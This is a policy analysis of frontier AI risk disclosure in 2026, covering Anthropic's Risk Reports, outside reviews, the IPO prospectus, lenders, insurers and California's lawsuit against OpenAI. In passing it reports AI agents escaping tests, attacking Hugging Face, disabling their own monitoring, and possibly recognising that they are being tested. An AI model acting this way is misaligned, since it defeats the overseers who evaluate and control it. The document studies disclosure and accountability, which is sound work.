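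Some of the blanks hardly matter, such as the coverage of the safeguards, which was secondary because the argument relied on what the model couldn't do. The missing scale matters much more. Anthropic wrote that it had no consensus on how likely a catastrophe from automated research was, which is hard to reconcile with a confident "very low" unless the disagreement was about more capable future models. An entry with a range would have shown whether it was.

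The evidence table would also have listed the survey result as "15 of 16 answered below 50%, the lowest option; one didn't answer", which doesn't support "very low". METR recommended asking more staff, using more neutral wording, and either adding an option for less than 1% or letting people give any percentage.

In the same survey, staff estimated how much the model had raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, meaning twice as much work done. Staff may be poor judges of this, and doubling one person's output doesn't double the pace of research. But a separate line for productivity would have drawn attention to METR's point about speeding up research without fully automating it.

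The survey did contain a prediction that Anthropic could have checked, about whether Opus 4.6, with better software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The company could have reported the result by the summer. Anthropic had also estimated in February that progress was fairly steady, but by August it was seeing signs that models were speeding up research, as Axios reports. Without a February forecast, readers can't tell whether those signs came sooner than the company expected.

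Anthropic seems to have since started adding the missing comparison with other dangerous fields. For the August report, it consulted 31 specialists about fields including chips, robotics, biotechnology and military systems, according to San Juan 8's Spanish-language news story *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*.

### What only a reviewer should see

A developer can't publish the full questions from a weapons test, because they could help an attacker and might end up in the next model's training data. But most of the eight entries need only counts, definitions and dates, which reveal very little.

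| Subject | Public | Reviewer only |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Number of questions, scores, uncertainty, one redacted example | Full questions and answers |
| Prompting | The kinds of method used and the effort spent | Techniques that get past safeguards |
| Staff surveys | Wording, answer options, counts, follow-up procedure | Individual replies and conversations |
| Safeguards | Share of use covered, measured failure rate | The location of any open gap, how the monitors work |
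| Incidents | What happened and what the developer changed | Logs, customers' names, weaknesses not yet fixed |
| Training | Whether a change makes old results a poor guide | The method itself |

An open gap in a safeguard is the hardest case for disclosure. If a developer announces, for example, that its filters don't run on contractors' conversations, attackers will learn where to go, but saying nothing would mislead everyone else. The developer could immediately publish a lower coverage figure, tell the reviewer where the gap is, and reveal the details after closing it.

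STREAM similarly lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Bank supervisors already hold the confidential returns behind a Pillar 3 report, but an AI developer would have to find a reviewer.

Others could copy METR's method for reviewing redactions, which asks how much the developer removed, whether the stated reason is right, whether the redaction balances the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affects any of METR's disagreements. METR found five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Four were labelled as intellectual property, but one of those contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR thought all five were reasonable but that Anthropic could have published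 part of one passage. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to ask every reviewer whether the redactions were appropriate. Reviewers should also assess evidence that the developer never put in the report, which METR did not do for the material it saw in private.

Readers also need to know what a reviewer saw. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, and they began *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by describing their terms. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review but did neither, and they made only minor changes after hearing its comments. They expected better terms in future because Anthropic had since announced wider access for outside evaluators. Reviewers working on those terms can find weak reasoning, but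 they probably couldn't have found February's miscounted survey answer, which was revealed in correspondence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes grading audits into "AI Assurance Levels" and lists the kinds of access an auditor can have, which would make outside reviews easier to compare. It also discusses the risks of letting developers pay their own auditors. An entry on outside review could state the assurance level, the auditor's access, the time allowed, who paid and who could block publication.

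Anthropic also tried a reviewer with much wider access, Claude Mythos 5, which took 24 minutes to check the August section on misalignment using internal messages, confidential documents and the company's code. Clubic reports that the review found the section honest and broadly accurate, but one passage more reassuring than the facts justified. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed on a collection of alignment research. This was a useful finding that a human with only the text would have missed. But Mythos 5 was one of the models whose misalignment the section assessed, so its approval can't count as outside review.

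## Who can act on the reports, and where disclosure fails

Even a complete risk assessment changes nothing unless a reader can penalize the developer for taking too much risk. Pillar 3 relied mainly on banks' creditors to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI had few comparable readers until 2026, when lenders began financing Anthropic's chips on a large scale and Anthropic sold shares to the public.

### Shareholders

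Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. To sell them, the company had to file a prospectus (Form S-1) listing the risks to shareholders. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risks took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, an AI competitor. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

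A specialist in share offerings says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are normal. They also help protect the company from lawsuits, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company.

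Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic conceded in an earlier draft that models' possible awareness of its tests creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". That sentence was more informative than most of the list, and the limitation weakens every clean test result in Anthropic's Risk Reports. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic had said in September that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July.

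Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold about 980 million at $83 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). By the following Tuesday they had fallen to $81.90 (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*), but that week's coverage focused on the company's spending and profits, not on catastrophes.

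At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, well below the $2 trillion under discussion in early October. Part of that gap might be a discount for risk. But *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the rally in AI shares had already weakened over spending and demand, so we can't tell from the price how much of the gap is due to risk.

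Shareholders have a reason to read the Risk Reports. In the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), an investment researcher said the immediate question was whether "model misbehavior" would stop companies like Anthropic from growing. But Anthropic published the August report before its shares were trading on an exchange. Its policy requires another report by mid-February 2027, which researchers should be able to use for an event study.

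Shareholders who dislike what they read can sell, but they can't vote the managers out, because Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that the company would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This voting structure protects the company from shareholder pressure to take less risk as well as pressure to take more.

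OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 may be better evidence that safety affects access to investors' money. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, reports that in September Altman, the chief executive, cited safety and alignment work and called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. If safety was the reason, OpenAI acted before any shareholder could punish it, and Bliss and Flannery's test would have missed that kind of discipline. But safety may not have been the only reason, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the first half of the year as "pretty rough" for sales to business customers. Perez (2026), in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*, reports that Brockman now expects the company to be ready in 2027.

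### Lenders

Anthropic's lenders are closer to the readers Pillar 3 was designed for. They lose money if the company fails, and no government has promised to rescue them. In June 2026 KBRA, a credit rating agency smaller than Moody's, S&P and Fitch, rated Anthropic BB+, one notch below investment grade. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language account of documents obtained by the Financial Times, reports that KBRA had no free cash flow figures and used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model.

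The rating applied to about $4.4 billion of junior debt, which paid around 8.5%. Senior debt in the same deal, which the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed, paid 5.75%. So lenders wanted roughly 2.75 percentage points more when they depended on Anthropic for repayment.

Suppose a Risk Report convinced the junior lenders that the chance of a catastrophe that would ruin Anthropic was 1% a year, not 0.1%, and that they would lose 60% of their money if it happened. They should want another 0.54 percentage points of interest, or about $24 million a year, which Anthropic takes in about every three hours. The cost would grow as Anthropic borrows more. Banks are preparing another $60 billion of debt, $18 billion of it junior, but the extra interest on that junior debt would be only about $97 million a year.

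Lenders have reacted strongly to a different disclosure. In an amended filing in November, Anthropic disclosed commitments to spend about $900 billion, nearly all on computing. Forecasters had expected the company to get an investment-grade rating by the end of the year. After the filing, bond managers expected the main agencies to rate it as junk, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). Lenders could compare the spending figure with revenue, which they can't do with a change from "very low" to "low".

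### Insurers

An insurer that covers a developer's liability has to pay when the developer's models harm third parties. It could demand private evidence before quoting a price, and charge less to developers with better safeguards.

So far insurers have mostly narrowed their cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published three optional clauses that exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that many leading insurers have filed to use them. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar wording will spread to other policies, including those that protect directors.

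A blanket exclusion gives a developer no reason to improve its report, because the insurer refuses to cover any developer, however careful. Insurers are in much the same position as Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, who could only stay or leave.

Cyber insurance is less settled. Insurers including QBE and Beazley began reviewing their policy wording after agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from tests, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. In December, Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found that cyber insurers had not yet widely adopted AI exclusions that would affect a victim like Hugging Face. Coverage for the developer whose agent escaped is much less certain. The victim's insurer might therefore pay first and then try to recover the money from the developer, so it would have a reason to look for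 mistakes in the developer's published safety claims.

Brokers find the market confusing too. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes it as split, with no clear standard. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of Marsh, one of the largest brokers, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Some specialists sell AI cover, but for losses such as false outputs and underperforming models, which should happen often enough to leave a record. No insurer is publicly known to have changed its terms because of a developer's risk assessment.

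### Customers

Business customers could probably hurt a developer fastest. They risk leaked data, damaged systems and lawsuits from their own clients, and many can switch to a rival's model. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the L.A. Times, and neither had a long-term contract. Their business was worth more than $1 billion.

There is little sign that customers left over the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In the July–September quarter, OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 70% and its sales to businesses doubled, by Brockman's account. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the same quarter, although it had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Some customers may have left, or asked for assurances in private, without affecting those totals.

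Thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth that quarter mainly to customers disliking several of its recent models, and also mentions concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable model. Customers seem to notice terms that affect their own data, but an attack on another company gives them less reason to leave, especially if every leading developer has had one.

### Employees, journalists and researchers

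Employees know the most, but they also have a financial interest in a reassuring Risk Report, which helps protect the value of their shares. Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, and most of the rest stays locked up for months. Employees also have some formal power because their special shares let them join the founders in overruling the Trust.

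There is little evidence that staff objections work. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal warnings about ChatGPT. If so, employees objected and the company ignored them. California now protects safety staff who report serious dangers, but no publicly known case has tested that protection for a report about a catastrophic risk.

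Journalists have little at stake, and their main power is to get other people's attention. Reuters reported the warnings in Anthropic's draft prospectus about four weeks before the company filed it publicly. The Next Web reported on the gap in Anthropic's biological filters.

Researchers can find the errors only in what developers let them examine. On 16 November OpenAI announced that it was bringing in METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, to evaluate its models' safety. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* notes that California had sued the company the same day.

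### Governments

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the strongest response so far by any reader of developers' disclosures. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He is suing for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than the $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53.

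*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally could disable their monitoring. Bonta also cites research the company published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. OpenAI replies that he has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and points to the detailed reports it has published since July.

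A government can demand documents and impose penalties, but its budget can depend on the companies whose reports it reads. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued, but only after an attack that was already widely known.

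### Harm that falls on strangers

Even a perfectly informed shareholder may prefer a dangerous developer, because other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs Anthropic $2 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the safeguard is worth $10 billion a year to the potential victims. Shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, which was about $1.1 trillion at the offer price on the shares then outstanding. The safeguard is therefore worth at most $1.1 billion a year to them, which is less than it costs.

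The usual reply, making the developer liable for the damage, works only if the company can afford to pay for it. If the damage were $500 billion and Anthropic had to pay all of it, shareholders would gain as much from preventing it as the victims would. In the $10 trillion case, the company would lose everything it has, but shareholders would still be unwilling to pay for the safeguard.

Shareholders with money in many companies have a somewhat better incentive, since a catastrophe would hurt their other investments too. But public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders. No market price can reflect the risk of extinction because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if it happened.

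Courts have only begun to test liability for this kind of risk. Besides California's case, a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran.

### Losses that haven't happened yet

Insurers set prices from past claims, so even dozens of escapes would have little effect on premiums if none led to a claim. The escapes that developers had disclosed by August caused no reported damage.

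Records of near misses are the best available substitute. Suppose that none of Bonta's 80 incidents did damage and that they were independent. The rule from the previous section, three divided by the number of trials, would then put an upper limit of nearly 4% on the share of incidents that do damage. Another 80 incidents could still include three harmful ones, so such a record would be only mildly reassuring. It would also be weak evidence about a much more capable model.

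Developers have partly tried this approach. OpenAI says it has created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions, and California collects reports of critical incidents. But the state's public account of those incidents will be anonymized, so an insurer couldn't use it to charge one developer more than another.

### Secrets and borrowed trust

Some evidence would help attackers, so only a reviewer can see it, as in METR's reviews. The public then has to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence behind it. KBRA's rating of Anthropic had the same problem, because a reader who saw only "BB+" would not have known that the agency had no cash flow figures. METR reduces the problem by describing the access it had, which puts very little burden on developers.

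Confidential review also helps when a developer tunes its models or reports to the measures outsiders use. A developer that knows which questions readers will ask can improve its answers without becoming safer. The secret test questions from the previous section would make this harder, unless the model recognises that it is being tested. METR tried something close to this when it tested four developers' internal models itself.

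### When candour becomes evidence

OpenAI disclosed that agents could disable their monitoring, which is the kind of information a risk assessment should contain. Within weeks, the disclosure appeared in a lawsuit against the company. Prosecutors shouldn't have to ignore what a company publishes about its own failures, but the lawsuit gives other developers a reason to be vague, in addition to the incentive SB 53 already creates.

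Suppose publishing an incident adds $20 million to a developer's expected legal costs, while a concealed incident has a one in five chance of coming out. Concealing it then has an expected cost of $4 million plus a fifth of any penalty for concealment. Publishing is cheaper only if that penalty exceeds $80 million, which is 80 times the maximum SB 53 allows per violation.

A higher penalty for concealment would help, as would a lower penalty for problems that the developer reports promptly. California takes a small step toward the lower penalty by exempting incident reports from its public records law. Protecting employees raises the chance that a hidden incident comes out. If that chance is one in two, the penalty needed to deter concealment falls to $20 million.

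Under securities law, a company can be liable for a materially false statement in a prospectus even if it made an honest mistake, whereas SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic therefore has more reason to be careful about a safety claim in its S-1 than about the same claim in a Risk Report. But securities law compensates investors for their losses on the shares and does nothing for other people the model harms. It also does little about vague ratings such as "low". Fixing those would take a required scale.

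### A transparency score that fell

Competition gives developers another reason to publish less. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about subjects such as training data, computing power and how their models are used after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition.

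Part of that fall came from changes to the index. The researchers added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the three averages aren't strictly comparable. But the new indicators make it harder for a company to keep its score by answering the same questions each year.

IBM, which has fewer secrets about frontier models to protect, scored 95 on the index, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. Most of the leading developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but see little to gain from a high one. The index measures openness rather than risk, so a high score isn't evidence that a model is safe.

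Rivals would benefit from knowing more about each other. Asked in November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, Altman said he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing. He called for shared safety standards and more transparency among competitors. The obvious way to get that transparency is to require it by law, because then no developer has to disclose what its rivals keep secret. SB 53 does require summaries, but it took effect after the latest scores, so they don't reflect its effects.

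Developers would still race if they all disclosed equally. In Thezvi's reading, Anthropic's prospectus told investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and that it won't slow down alone. On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, which seems to promise more than the prospectus does. A reader with every fact about the risk would still have to guess which statement the company will follow when a rival is ahead.

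### Reports that arrive after the model is in use

When Anthropic published its August report, its staff were already using Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios. An outsider who found a serious flaw in the report would have been too late to prevent that use. California requires a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a model, but not before its own staff start using the model.

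Fixed publication dates, which Anthropic has adopted, stop a developer from delaying a report until the news is good. But they don't ensure that the report comes out before the decision it describes. For that, the developer would have to publish its assessment, or at least show it to a reviewer, before beginning large-scale internal use.

Anthropic went through a process like this to sell its shares. It sent a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June, as Anthropic (2026) announced, and could not go public until the SEC finished its review. Investors then had about three weeks to read the public version before the company priced the shares. No developer has had to do the same for a model. A review lasting nearly six months would be too slow, because the next model would often be ready before it ended. But even 30 days would give a reviewer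 time to object before the company's staff came to depend on the model.
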